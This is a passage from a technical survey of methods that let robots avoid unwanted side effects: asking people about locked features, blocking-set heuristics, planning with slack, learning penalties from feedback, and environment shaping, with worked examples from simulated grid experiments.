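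The second result, query dominance, lets the planner discard individual questions without calculating their regret. Asking about carpets 1 and 2 leaves the robot unable to use route 3. A question about carpets 1 and 4 doesn't include carpet 3 either, so it must have at least as much regret. In general, a new question can't improve on an earlier one unless it covers some part of the earlier question's worst-case policy that the earlier question missed.

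Neither result guarantees less computation. In another layout that Zhang and colleagues describe, the pool grows until it contains every relevant feature, and the algorithm has to evaluate every pair.

### The carpet experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated 6 × 6 grid, where a robot must get from the bottom left corner to a switch at the top right. It can move up, right, or diagonally up and to the right. Ten carpets lie on randomly chosen squares, and the robot doesn't know whether it is allowed to dirty any of them. Crossing a carpet has a cost of 0, and crossing a bare square has a random cost between 0 and 1. The left column and the top row never have carpets, so the robot always has a safe route. They ran 1,500 trials with different carpet positions.

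They compared six ways of choosing the question:

- brute force, which evaluates every set of *k* relevant features;
- MMRQ-*k*;
- a greedy heuristic adapted from work on recommender systems, which repeatedly adds the features of the current question's worst-case policy;
- *k* relevant features at random;
- *k* unknown features at random, relevant or not;
- no question.

In *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) put regret on a scale where the best possible question scores 0 and a useless one scores 1. MMRQ-*k* and brute force both found a minimax-regret question in every case, but MMRQ-*k* took much less time. Brute force became so slow that they report its times only for *k* = 1, 2 and 3. They found that the greedy heuristic is faster than both but can miss the best question. In the example with three carpets, it starts with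 the best route, uses up its two features on carpets 1 and 2, and stops.

The choice of method mattered most at intermediate values of *k*. With a small *k*, the greedy heuristic often picked the right features, and with *k* close to ten, the robot could ask about nearly every feature, so all the methods found good questions. MMRQ-*k* had its largest advantage at *k* = 4 with ten relevant features, where there are 210 possible questions. The advantage might be larger at *k* = 5, which gives 252 questions, but the detailed comparison by number of relevant features covers only *k* = 2 and *k* = 4.

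Another version of the experiment measured the average loss instead of the worst, using a simulated person who allowed each change with a fixed probability. When permission was very unlikely, questions rarely helped and the choice of method made little difference. When permission was almost certain, the greedy heuristic did as well as MMRQ-*k*. In between, MMRQ-*k* did better, although it doesn't use probabilities.

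These results support the claim that the search is efficient, but only in one small world where every unknown feature is a carpet. No real person answered any questions. In a Cambridge seminar, *Approaches to avoiding negative side effects*, Garriga Alonso (2018) described the method as reasonably efficient to compute but doubted that the human feedback would scale well. The limit *k* keeps the number of answers small by design. But in a larger building, a robot with two hundred relevant features and one question about four of them would have to treat at least 196 as locked, and its plan might be very slow.

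### What the answers have to be like

The method assumes that an answer about one feature reveals nothing about any other. Sometimes this only wastes questions. For example, if the person feels the same way about all the boxes, the robot could ask about one and use the rest of its question for something else.

The problem is more serious when a change is acceptable only in combination with others. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person who doesn't mind open interior doors as long as the exterior doors stay shut. If the robot asks separately whether it may open an interior door and an exterior door, the person may say yes to both, each time assuming that the other door will be shut. The robot then opens both and the cat gets out, even though the person answered honestly and the robot changed only what it had permission to change.

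The planner could represent such conditions, but then DomPolicies has to plan for every relevant combination of feature values, and in the worst case there are as many combinations as states. A simpler extension handles what Zhang and colleagues call revertible features, such as doors that the robot may open if it shuts them before it finishes. The robot can now ask whether a door is locked and whether the door has to be shut again. In their experiments, the greedy heuristic used both parts of a two-part question on door d2. MMRQ-*k* asked whether d2 and the carpet were locked, because shutting a door takes only one step, so permission to leave it open helps little.

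Answers also have to be correct, because a yes removes the feature from the ban for good. A mistaken yes can lead to the damage the question was meant to prevent, while a mistaken no makes the robot slower. If a person wrongly says yes to 5% of questions about locked features, a robot that asks about four locked features will receive at least one wrong permission about 19% of the time. Zhang and colleagues adapted their definition of regret from Regan and Boutilier's *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which leaves unreliable answers to future work. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that feedback from people may be biased, delayed or both.

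In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues also assume that the person understands the planner's features and that only the robot changes them. A carpet or a box is easy to understand, but the person still has to know which box a question refers to. If a carpet can only be "clean" or "dirty", then "dirty" covers both a faint footprint and a trail of mud, and someone who would accept only the footprint cannot answer correctly. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider it largely an open problem to describe states and actions in a way that people can interpret when answering a planner's questions.

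A yes-or-no answer also can't express a trade-off, such as accepting a dirty carpet only if it saves enough time. The planner calculates the time saved before it asks, so it could include this in the question, but the method doesn't require it.

None of this helps with a feature that is missing from the model, since the robot doesn't treat it as locked and can't ask about it.

### Where approximation is safe

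In a large building, the planner may have to approximate the choice of question. This is safe because the robot never carries out the plans in DomPolicies and MMRQ-*k*. It uses them only to pick a question, and after the answer it computes a new policy that changes only free features. If the approximation produces a useless question, the robot still has the safe plan it started with.

The planner can therefore take many shortcuts at this stage. It can leave out dominating policies that change more than *k* unknown features, since the robot could never get permission to change them all with one question. It can also treat a door as revertible even if the person would sometimes let the robot leave it open.

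Zhang and colleagues warn that using approximate methods to compute the robot's policy for larger problems may give up the guarantee of safety, of the best value, or both. For example, in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011) estimate the value of a state by adding up simple functions that each depend on a few features. This lets them handle problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states. A policy computed this way can come close to the best total reward and still occasionally dirty a locked carpet, if the designer has expressed the ban as a large penalty.

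Zhang and colleagues mention that the ban can also be imposed by removing the unsafe actions from the model. If the planner first removes every action that might change a locked or unknown feature, a poor approximation can only make it choose badly among the remaining actions. The robot may then take a long route or fail to reach the switch, but it won't dirty the carpet, as long as the model lists everything each action can do.

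Zhang and colleagues suggest asking about a single box when all the boxes are guaranteed to have the same status. If the robot only assumes they do, it may move a box of glasses because the person allowed it to move a box of towels.

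## Asking until a safe plan is found or ruled out

The 2020 method of Zhang and colleagues handles cases like the room with the carpet and the boxes, where the robot starts without a safe plan. Their planner asks about one feature at a time and uses each answer to choose the next question. It stops when it has a safe plan or can prove that none exists. If none exists, it tells the person that it can't reach the goal safely. The method is designed to ask as few questions as possible on average.

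In that room, two questions are always enough. The robot can cross the carpet if it is free, or go around the boxes if door d2 is free. If both are locked, there is no safe plan. Permission to move a box could only make the trip faster.

A plan now counts as safe only if it also reaches the goal, since a robot that stood still would change nothing. The planner can use the linear program from the last section to test whether a safe plan has been found or ruled out. If the program has a solution with every unknown feature locked, the robot has a safe plan. If it has no solution even with every unknown feature free, no safe plan exists.

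### Two routes and three carpets

Suppose a robot has two routes to a switch. Both cross carpet 1, then the upper route crosses carpet 2 and the lower route crosses carpet 3. The planner has the probability that each carpet is free, which is 0.5 for carpet 1 and 0.6 for each of the others. The answers are independent.

An obvious heuristic is to choose the plan most likely to be safe and ask about the feature in it that is most likely to be free. Here, the heuristic asks about carpet 2 first. If carpet 2 is locked, it asks about carpet 3 next and carpet 1 last. The table compares this order with starting at carpet 1.

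| Carpet 1 | Carpet 2 | Carpet 3 | Probability | Questions, carpet 1 first | Questions, carpet 2 first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| locked | free | either | 0.30 | 1 | 2 |
| locked | locked | free | 0.12 | 1 | 3 |
| locked | locked | locked | 0.08 | 1 | 2 |
| free | free | either | 0.30 | 2 | 2 |
| free | locked | free | 0.12 | 3 | 3 |
| free | locked | locked | 0.08 | 3 | 2 |
| **Average** | | | | **1.70** | **2.24** |

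Starting with carpet 1 is the best possible order, because a "no" there rules out both routes at once.

The obvious heuristic would ask questions in the wrong order even if the upper route were the only one. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reviews the best orders for simple cases. The planner should start with the permission it is least likely to get if a plan needs all of several permissions, and with the one it is most likely to get if any one is enough. The heuristic starts with the most likely permission in a plan that needs both, which takes 1.6 questions on average instead of 1.5.

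### Blocking sets

Zhang and colleagues find better questions by keeping two lists. One contains the plans worth considering (the dominating policies from the previous section), each written as the set of unknown features it changes. Here these sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

The other list contains what the paper calls irreducible infeasible sets, or blocking sets in plainer terms. A set of unknown features is a blocking set if

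1. no safe plan exists when all the features in the set are locked and all other unknown features are free, and
2. freeing any one feature in the set makes a safe plan possible.

The blocking sets here are {1} and {2, 3}. The idea comes from work on linear programs with contradictory constraints, where an analyst looks for the fewest constraints to delete. A planner needs the person's permission to delete a constraint.

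The planner can stop asking once it has found either a free feature in every blocking set, which gives it a safe plan, or a locked feature in every plan, which proves that there is no safe plan. Both tasks are set-cover problems, where the aim is to cover every item on a list with as few choices as possible. The planner chooses each question, but the person's answer determines which of the two tasks it advances, whereas in ordinary set cover the program decides what each choice covers.

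Suppose the planner asks about carpet 2. If it is free, the planner removes {2, 3} from the list of blocking sets and shortens the plan {1, 2} to {1}. If it is locked, the planner removes the plan {1, 2} and shortens the blocking set {2, 3} to {3}. The planner stops asking when either list is empty.

### The set-cover heuristic

The simpler of the paper's two heuristics scores each feature by the progress it can expect on both lists. If *p* is the probability that the feature is free,

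score = *p* × (share of remaining blocking sets containing it) + (1 − *p*) × (share of remaining plans containing it)

Carpet 1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. Carpets 2 and 3 each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the planner correctly starts with carpet 1.

Zhang and colleagues prove that progress on each list is adaptive submodular, which means that the expected gain from a question never increases as other answers come in. Golovin and Krause introduced this property in *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010). When a planner has only one list to cover, the property guarantees that always asking the question with the largest expected gain comes reasonably close to the best order. With two lists, the planner doesn't know which one it will be able to finish, and Zhang and colleagues left a guarantee for that case to future work.

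However, one follows from an earlier result. *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (Deshpande, Hellerstein and Kletenik, 2013) studies how to evaluate a yes/no formula when learning each variable has a cost. In the planner's terms, its method multiplies the number of remaining blocking sets *K* by the number of remaining plans *D*. The product reaches zero as soon as either list is empty, so the rule is to ask the question that lowers it most on average.

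Take a feature that is in *a* of the blocking sets and *b* of the plans. A "yes" lowers the product by *aD* and a "no" lowers it by *bK*. The expected reduction, as a share of *KD*, is

*p* × *a*/*K* + (1 − *p*) × *b*/*D*

which is exactly the set-cover score. When all questions cost the same, the two rules always agree. The average number of questions is therefore at most 1 + ln(*KD*) times the minimum, with *K* and *D* counted at the start. For the three carpets, this allows 2.39 × 1.7, or about 4.1 questions, which is more than there are carpets. The guarantee is informative only for larger problems.

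The guarantee also requires the answers to be independent. Deshpande and colleagues relied on a bound from Golovin and Krause, but its proof had a flaw. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) reports that later work proved the same bound for independent answers. It also gives examples without independence where the greedy rule exceeds the bound by at least 30%. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) gives a weaker logarithmic guarantee that holds even without independence, as long as the problem remains adaptive submodular.

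### The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic

The set-cover heuristic can waste questions on a list it will probably never finish. Suppose carpet 1 is free with probability 0.9 and carpets 2 and 3 with probability 0.1 each. A safe plan then exists only 17% of the time, so the planner should try to prove that there is none. But the heuristic scores carpet 1 at 0.55 and the others at 0.5, so the planner asks about carpet 1 first. The answer is usually "yes", and the planner usually still has to ask about the other two. This takes 2.71 questions on average. Starting with carpets 2 and 3 takes 2.09, because both are usually locked and the planner can then stop.

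The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic takes account of which result is likely. It estimates the number of questions still needed as the sum of two terms:

- P(a safe plan exists) × (number of remaining blocking sets) / (most blocking sets that one question can be expected to cross off)
- P(no safe plan exists) × (number of remaining plans) / (most plans that one question can be expected to cross off)

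For each possible question, the planner averages this estimate over the two answers, and it asks the question with the lowest average.

| First question | Estimate after "free" | Estimate after "locked" | Average estimate | True average still needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carpet 1 | 3.70 | 0 | 3.33 | 1.71 |
| Carpet 2 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.09 |

The planner correctly chooses carpet 2 (or carpet 3, which is equivalent). The estimates are too high because both terms can count the same question. When asking about a single carpet is enough to settle the outcome, each term equals 1, so the estimate is 2 even though only one question is needed. These overestimates do no harm as long as the ranking is right.

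The heuristic needs more computation because the planner has to calculate the probability that a safe plan exists. Zhang and colleagues do this by going through every combination of free and locked features. With fourteen features, there are 16,384 combinations.

### A shortcut that misses blocking sets

Zhang and colleagues list the blocking sets by taking every set of relevant features that shares exactly one feature with each plan. This method gives the correct sets for the three carpets, {1} and {2, 3}, but it doesn't work in general.

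Suppose a robot has to stack two boxes to reach a switch, and the room contains three. Its plans change boxes {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Locking boxes 1 and 2 makes every plan fail, and freeing either one makes a plan possible again, so {1, 2} is a blocking set by the paper's definition. But the shortcut excludes it because it shares two features with the plan that moves boxes 1 and 2, and it excludes the other two pairs for the same reason. No other set passes either, because locking a single box leaves one plan possible, and the set of all three boxes shares two features with each plan.

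The list of blocking sets is therefore empty from the start. The algorithm treats an empty list as proof that a safe plan exists, so it would stop without asking the questions that might have given the robot a plan. The linear program would then have no solution, so the robot would do no damage.

The correct list consists of the minimal hitting sets of the plans. A hitting set shares at least one element with every set in a collection, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it does the same (*An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes*, 2025). In the contradictory logical formulas that paper studies, minimal conflicts and minimal corrections are related in the same way. *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2026) traces this relation to Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults and lists several algorithms that use it.

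Every set the shortcut finds is a blocking set, but it finds all of them only for some layouts. It does so for what Ünlüyurt calls series-parallel networks, which consist of smaller networks placed one after another or side by side. The three carpets form such a network, with carpet 1 first, followed by carpets 2 and 3 side by side.

The shortcut can fail when two routes are linked. Suppose the upper route crosses carpets 1 and 2, the lower route crosses carpets 3 and 4, and a passage with carpet 5 joins their midpoints. The shortcut finds {1, 3} and {2, 4} but misses {1, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 5}. If the person frees carpets 1 and 4, the planner's list is empty, but the robot still can't get from carpet 1 to carpet 4 without crossing carpet 5.

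A complete list can be very long. Ten separate routes with two carpets each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 blocking sets, because each blocking set contains one carpet from every route.

Even with the right list, the set-cover heuristic sometimes gives good and bad questions the same score. Each of the three boxes is in two of the three plans and two of the three blocking sets, so each scores 2/3, whatever its probability of being free. Ünlüyurt describes an efficient rule for finding the best order when any *k* of *n* permissions are enough. If the boxes are free with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, following this rule means asking about the 0.5 box first, which takes 2.1 questions on average. Starting with either of the others takes at least 2.46.

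### The carpet experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested their heuristics on a 6 × 6 grid like the one in the last section, with five randomly placed walls added. They ran 200 trials for each setting, with new positions for the walls and carpets each time.

In their first experiment, the number of carpets ranged from 10 to 14, and each carpet had a random probability of being free. They compared the heuristics with an exact method that treats the questioning itself as an MDP. Each state records whether every relevant feature is free, locked or unknown, so *n* features give 3ⁿ states, or 59,049 for 10 and about 4.8 million for 14. With 14 carpets, the exact method took 41 seconds per question. The two heuristics took less than about 12 seconds.

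Both methods came close to the fewest possible questions, and the inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic came closer. All the methods averaged between roughly 1.5 and 3 questions, so a good order saved the person at most about 1.5 questions on average compared with a poor one. Switching from a good heuristic to the exact method would save even less, and the person would wait much longer for each question.

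The choice of method mattered more when most carpets were likely to have the same status. Zhang and colleagues fixed the number of carpets at 14 and drew the probabilities from a range of width 0.5, starting at 0–0.5 and moving upwards. The average number of questions was between about 2 and 4. A version of the set-cover heuristic that uses only blocking sets did well when permission was likely, and one that uses only plans did well when it was unlikely. The two full heuristics did well throughout. Another method, which picks the question most likely to settle whether a safe plan exists, was close to the set-cover heuristic in the first experiment but did much worse in parts of this one.

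The largest test used a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets and 20 walls. If all 40 carpets were relevant, the exact method would have about 10¹⁹ states. The planner spent at most five seconds building its lists, then chose questions from what it had found. It used the linear program to decide when to stop, because an incomplete list might become empty too early. Using the linear program also protects against the faulty shortcut, which could have caused false stops in the smaller grids.

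Zhang and colleagues also compared their methods with an oracle that already has every answer and asks only the questions needed to prove the result. The averages ranged from about 1 to 9 questions, and the inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic again came closest to the oracle. No real planner could match the oracle, because a planner has to search for the right questions. For example, if any one of ten carpets would do, the oracle asks about a free one first, while a planner may ask about several others before finding it. Deshpande and colleagues show that this gap can grow with the logarithm of the number of features, even if the planner asks its questions in the best possible order.

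### Probabilities, effort and interruptions

These experiments simulated the person's answers and gave the planner the true probabilities. In practice, someone has to estimate them. If the estimated probabilities that the three carpets are free are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, but the true values are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the planner will start with carpet 1 and need 2.71 questions on average, instead of the 2.09 it would need with the true values. Bad estimates don't make the robot less safe, because it treats every feature as locked until the person frees it. They also can't make it give up wrongly, because that decision depends only on the answers.

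Like the single-question method, this one assumes that answers are independent. If carpets 2 and 3 always had the same status, then with the original probabilities, a planner that took this into account would need 1.5 questions on average, while one that assumed independence would still need 1.7. Such dependence can also violate adaptive submodularity, because a "yes" for one carpet raises the expected gain from asking about the other.

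Ghuge, Moondra and Singh (2026), in *Stochastic Function Certification with Correlations*, note that almost all work on such problems assumes the answers are independent. Without that assumption, even the case where any *k* of *n* permissions are enough becomes hard to approximate. They get better guarantees when the correlations between answers have a known structure, for example when each answer is "yes" if at least one of two hidden causes is present.

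Zong, Lehtonen and Rintanen (2026), in *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation*, give an exact algorithm that allows both dependent answers and questions with different costs. They also prove that calculating the lowest expected cost is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, even for formulas like the planner's, in which an extra permission never hurts. Their proof gives one question an enormous cost, so it doesn't settle the case where all questions cost the same.

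The best order of questions can change when some answers take more effort to get than others. Suppose carpet 1 belongs to a neighbour whom the person has to phone. With the original probabilities, the planner should start with carpet 2 instead if the answer about carpet 1 takes more than about 4.4 times as much effort as each of the others.

Asking one question at a time also interrupts the person repeatedly. Ünlüyurt describes versions of the problem in which several tests can share a fixed cost. For the three carpets, the best choice is always one of these:

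| Way of asking | Average interruptions | Average answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One carpet at a time | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Carpets 1 and 2 together, then 3 if needed | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| All three at once | 1.0 | 3.0 |

If an interruption is less trouble than an answer, the planner should ask about one carpet at a time. If an interruption is more than four times as much trouble as an answer, the planner should ask about all three carpets at once. In between, the planner should ask about carpets 1 and 2 together first.

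The first safe plan the planner finds may be slow, because the method considers the number of questions but not the plan's quality. Zhang and colleagues suggest improving the plan afterwards with the single question from their 2018 paper, and leave to future work the task of steering the search towards better plans from the start. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses several forms of feedback, not only yes-or-no permissions, and also covers side effects that the robot can't avoid. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) found that asking questions barely changed which plans language-model agents considered, but users' reactions to concrete plans gave the agents information they couldn't recover on their own.

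## Learning a penalty from approvals, corrections and demonstrations

The planners in the last two sections start with a list of features they might change, and they treat each one as locked until a person frees it. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) introduced a method for a robot whose model describes its task well but has no information about side effects. The robot starts work immediately. When people notice damage, it learns from their feedback which actions to avoid.

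The method has three steps:

1. The robot collects feedback on particular actions in particular states.
2. A program uses this feedback to predict the penalty for every other action and state. The researchers use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
3. The robot plans again, taking the predicted penalties into account.

The method covers only side effects that are unwelcome but not dangerous, that always follow a given action in a given state, and that don't prevent the robot from finishing its task. The harm also has to appear immediately, so the method doesn't cover harm that depends on a sequence of actions.

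### The task first, side effects second

The robot plans with a lexicographic MDP, which has several objectives in order of importance. The name refers to dictionaries, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. Here the task comes first and side effects come second. In a strict ordering, the robot would consider side effects only when choosing between equally good ways of doing the task. Slack relaxes this by letting the robot accept a somewhat worse result on the task:

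minimise the expected penalty, subject to: expected task cost ≤ lowest possible task cost + slack

*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) introduced this model for cars that can drive themselves on some roads. A driver might accept a slightly longer journey to do less of the driving.

Suppose a robot can push a box to its goal by three routes:

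| Route | Task cost | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Across the rug | 10 | 10 |
| Across the doormat | 13 | 5 |
| Around both | 15 | 0 |

With no slack, the robot crosses the rug, and with a slack of 5, it goes around. With a slack of 3, it crosses the doormat if it has to choose a single route.

An impact penalty like those in the earlier section would add the two columns, with a weight *w* on the penalty. The totals are 10 + 10*w*, 13 + 5*w* and 15. The rug route has the lowest total when *w* is below 0.5, and the route around both does when *w* is above 0.5. No weight leads the robot to choose the doormat. Wray and colleagues prove that weighted sums can't always reproduce the policies that slack produces. Slack is also easier to interpret, because people can state it in the units of the task, such as extra minutes. To choose a weight, they would have to decide how many minutes a clean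 rug is worth.

### How much slack the robot needs

Saisubramanian and colleagues give a procedure for finding the smallest slack that avoids all side effects:

1. Find the best policy for the task alone. In the example, it costs 10.
2. Remove every action that causes a side effect.
3. Find the best policy again. It now costs 15.
4. Subtract one cost from the other. The slack is 5.

If no policy can complete the task after step 2, the side effects are unavoidable and the procedure returns an infinite slack, so a person has to choose a finite one. Saisubramanian uses the same figures in the talk *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, where a best cost of 10 and a slack of 5 allow any policy with a cost between 10 and 15.

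The procedure solves only two planning problems, but it depends on feedback to identify the harmful actions. If nobody has told the robot about the doormat, step 3 gives a cost of 13 and the slack is 3, which is too small for the harmless route.

The smallest slack that avoids all side effects may still be more than people will accept. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a case where a slack of 50% of the task cost avoids all side effects, while 25% leaves an expected penalty of 3. If the task costs 10, going from 25% to 50% adds 2.5 units of cost and removes 3 units of expected penalty, which may not be worthwhile. They suggest showing the user the results for several values of slack.

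### The cost of planning with slack

The way a planner spends the slack affects both the policy and the amount of computation. Wray and colleagues divide it among the individual actions. After planning for the task, their algorithm keeps only the actions that lose at most

(1 − γ) × slack

compared with the best action in the same state. With γ = 0.95 and a slack of 5, each action may lose at most 0.25. Even if every action loses this much, the discounted total is 0.25 / (1 − 0.95) = 5, so the robot never exceeds its slack.

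This limit can be far too strict. If the first step of the detour adds 1 to the task cost, the limit forbids that step, and the robot crosses the rug even though its slack would have covered the whole detour. Wray and colleagues describe the limit as a worst-case guarantee that designers can relax. In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein note that policies computed with such limits can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

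The alternative is to apply the slack to the expected cost of the whole task. The planner first finds the lowest task cost, then solves the problem again for the lowest penalty, with an upper limit on the expected task cost. It can use a linear program like the one Zhang and colleagues use to find safe policies, but that program grows exponentially with the number of features. Miura and colleagues replace it with a search that adds states only as needed. In their experiments, the search found optimal policies while leaving a large part of the state space unvisited.

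The best policy may have to be random. With a slack of 3, a robot that crosses the rug 40% of the time and goes around it the other 60% has an average task cost of 13 and an average penalty of 4. A robot that always crosses the doormat has the same task cost but a penalty of 5. Some people would rather have a robot that does the same thing every day, but finding the best policy without randomness is NP-hard, so no known algorithm always does it in polynomial time.

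### What each form of feedback asks of people

Saisubramanian and colleagues compare several ways for the robot to learn the penalties, only two of which reveal the exact penalty. In the others, the robot gives the same fixed penalty to every action it classifies as harmful. In the experiments, this is the highest penalty in the problem.

| Form of feedback | What the person does | What can go wrong |
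| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact penalties | gives a number for a randomly chosen action and state | people can't easily give accurate numbers |
| Strict approval | rejects a randomly chosen action if it does any harm | mild and severe harm look the same |
| Lenient approval | rejects it only if the harm is severe | the robot never learns about mild harm |
| Corrections | watches the robot, stops it when it does harm and names a better action | the robot assumes that all other actions in that state are harmful |
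| Demonstrations | does the whole task a few times | the robot assumes that its own plan is harmful wherever it differs |
| Exploration | nothing during learning, but someone has to build penalties into a simulator | the penalties may be wrong, and exploring the real world may be unsafe |

Suppose a person demonstrates the task by walking to the left of a table, while the robot had planned to go to the right. Both ways are harmless, but the robot learns to treat going right as harmful. It also learns nothing about the parts of the room that the person didn't enter. The robot doesn't copy the person's route, and couldn't if that route cost more than the slack allows.

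The forms of feedback require very different amounts of attention. A person can give a few demonstrations and leave, but has to watch the robot continuously to correct it. Approvals and exact penalties take one judgement at a time, but the questions may be hard to answer. The answer to "Is it all right to move left on this square?" depends on where the robot is going, which a randomly chosen action doesn't show.

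Corrections also come too late to prevent some damage, since the person may only notice the rug once the box is on it. Approvals don't have this problem, because the robot can ask about an action without carrying it out.

### The box-pushing and driving experiments

The researchers tested these forms of feedback in two simulated worlds, each with five 15 × 15 grids. In the first, a robot pushes a box to a goal as quickly as possible. The penalty is 10 for pushing it over one type of surface and 5 for pushing it over another. In the second, a car drives to a destination, at a cost of 1 for each fast move and 2 for each slow one. The penalty for driving fast through a puddle is 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise. The results are averages over 100 trials.

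When the side effects were avoidable, corrections needed the fewest samples. Exact penalties and strict approval also greatly reduced side effects with 500 samples. Lenient approval did worse because the robot kept causing mild harm. Demonstrations were better than no feedback but didn't always keep the penalty low, even when the robot received more of them.

To explore, the robot took a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time and otherwise followed its usual policy. All three versions learned enough within a reasonable number of episodes. They mostly covered the area around the usual route, but that is where the robot most needs information about harm.

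The researchers also tried a weighted penalty, adapted from the method of Krakovna and colleagues. It did poorly with penalties learned from random queries, regardless of the number of samples, but sometimes came close to the best possible result with a perfect model of the side effects. Weighting therefore seems to have been more sensitive to errors in the learned penalties.

To make side effects unavoidable, the researchers blocked every harmless route in the box-pushing world. For these cases they set the slack to 15% of the task cost, because the avoidable cases usually needed no more than that. The driving world has no unavoidable side effects, since the car can always slow down.

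Strict approval now did worse than before because it gives the rug and the doormat the same penalty. When a robot has to cross one of them, that penalty doesn't help it choose the less harmful option. Demonstrations did as well as the other methods here.

Reducing the slack to as little as 40% of the calculated value tended to increase side effects but changed the average task cost very little. Avoiding side effects therefore added little to the cost of the task in these worlds.

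### How hard the learning problem was

The researchers made the learning task easy by telling the program which features to use. In the box-pushing world, these were whether the robot was pushing the box and which of three types of surface it was on, giving six combinations. In the driving world, they were speed, puddle and pedestrian, giving eight. Someone who already knew what the robot had to learn could have explained it in one sentence. The method is meant for cases where nobody knows this beforehand. In those cases, the program may have to sort through many irrelevant features, and 500 samples may not be enough.

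When the researchers removed the surface type from the robot's state, the method did much less to prevent side effects. The robot received feedback that pushing the box was sometimes fine and sometimes not, and had no way to tell the cases apart. Removing puddles and pedestrians from the car's state also worsened the results.

The feedback in these experiments came from a simulated person who answered immediately and correctly. The researchers leave mistaken or delayed answers, and the combination of several forms of feedback, to future work.

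### Rearranging the surroundings

If the robot can't represent the rug, a person can still cover it. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) calls this environment shaping. Companies already do it to help robots work better. Amazon, for example, covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare.

The robot keeps its model and its goal. It shares a map of its surroundings with a person, who has a list of possible changes and a limit on how much harm is tolerable. The algorithm works like this:

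1. The robot plans its task and shows the person some sample runs.
2. The person estimates the penalty for side effects in these runs. If it is within the limit, they stop.
3. Otherwise, the person picks the change with the highest value of (reduction in penalty − cost of the change), assuming that the robot will behave as before. If no change is worth its cost, they stop.
4. The robot plans again with the new map. If it can no longer complete the task within its slack, the person drops the change.
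5. They go back to step 2, trying each change separately from the original layout, and keep the layout with the least harm.

In the box-pushing experiments, crossing the rug or knocking over a vase had a penalty of 5. Removing the rug cost 0.4 per unit of area, and covering it with a protective sheet cost 0.2. Suppose the robot crosses a rug of ten units once. Either change avoids the penalty of 5, but removing the rug costs 4 and covering it costs 2, so the person should cover it. For a rug of thirty units, the sheet costs 6, which is more than the penalty, so the person should leave the rug as it is. But if the robot does the same job ten times, the sheet costs only 0.6 per run, and the person should use it.

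Covering the rug doesn't change the robot's plan, because the rug isn't in its model, but blocking access to the rug forces the robot to find another route. Changes to the environment that don't affect the plan are safer, because they can't stop the robot from completing its task.

The algorithm never chooses a layout with more estimated harm than the original, but it may not bring the harm within the limit. In the worst case, the robot has to solve its planning problem again for every change on the list. People can reduce this work by setting a maximum number of changes to try. The algorithm then removes changes that have nearly the same result as one that is easier to make.

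Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested this with 24 possible changes on a 15 × 15 grid. After at most five sample runs, the simulated designer found a change that prevented all side effects without affecting the robot's plan, whether the side effects were avoidable or not. With 50 or more sample runs, the full search tried six changes, and a search limited to three did about equally well.

Learning from feedback did worse in this comparison, but it was at a disadvantage. The robot had no slack, so it couldn't take a longer route, and its state didn't include the rug.

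In the driving experiments, cars crossed a 25 × 15 grid with potholes. The penalty for driving fast through a pothole was 2 if it was shallow and 5 if it was deep. The cars had a slack of 25%. Trying all the changes prevented every side effect after ten sample runs. A search limited to four changes reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it.

The researchers then increased the number of cars from 10 to 300. A single change can help every car, but feedback has to reach each car separately. With 300 cars, the full search took about 752 seconds and the limited search about 491.

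The scoring rule counts drivers' lost time only if it exceeds their slack. It deducts 2 for filling a pothole and 0.5 per pothole for lowering the speed limit. If either change would prevent the harm, lowering the speed limit scores 1.5 higher, however many cars use the road. A city that cared about small delays for many drivers would have to add a deduction for them.

Unlike any of the planners in the earlier sections, shaping works even when the robot's model lacks the relevant feature. But it takes more work from people, who have to notice the harm, predict from a few examples what the robot will do, and sometimes move furniture. A permanent change may also interfere with other robots or later tasks.

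### Whether people would put up with it

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people about side effects that aren't dangerous. They gave a preliminary questionnaire to 500 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and invited 300 of them, all aged over 30, to the main survey. They analysed 180 valid responses for each of two scenarios, though Saisubramanian gives the number as 183 in the talk.

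In one scenario, a household robot sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor. In the other, a self-driving car drives fast over potholes or brakes hard at stop signs.

| | Household robot | Self-driving car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would tolerate the side effect | 77% | 88% for potholes, 57% for hard braking |
| Average tolerance, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| Trust unaffected | 52% | 51% |
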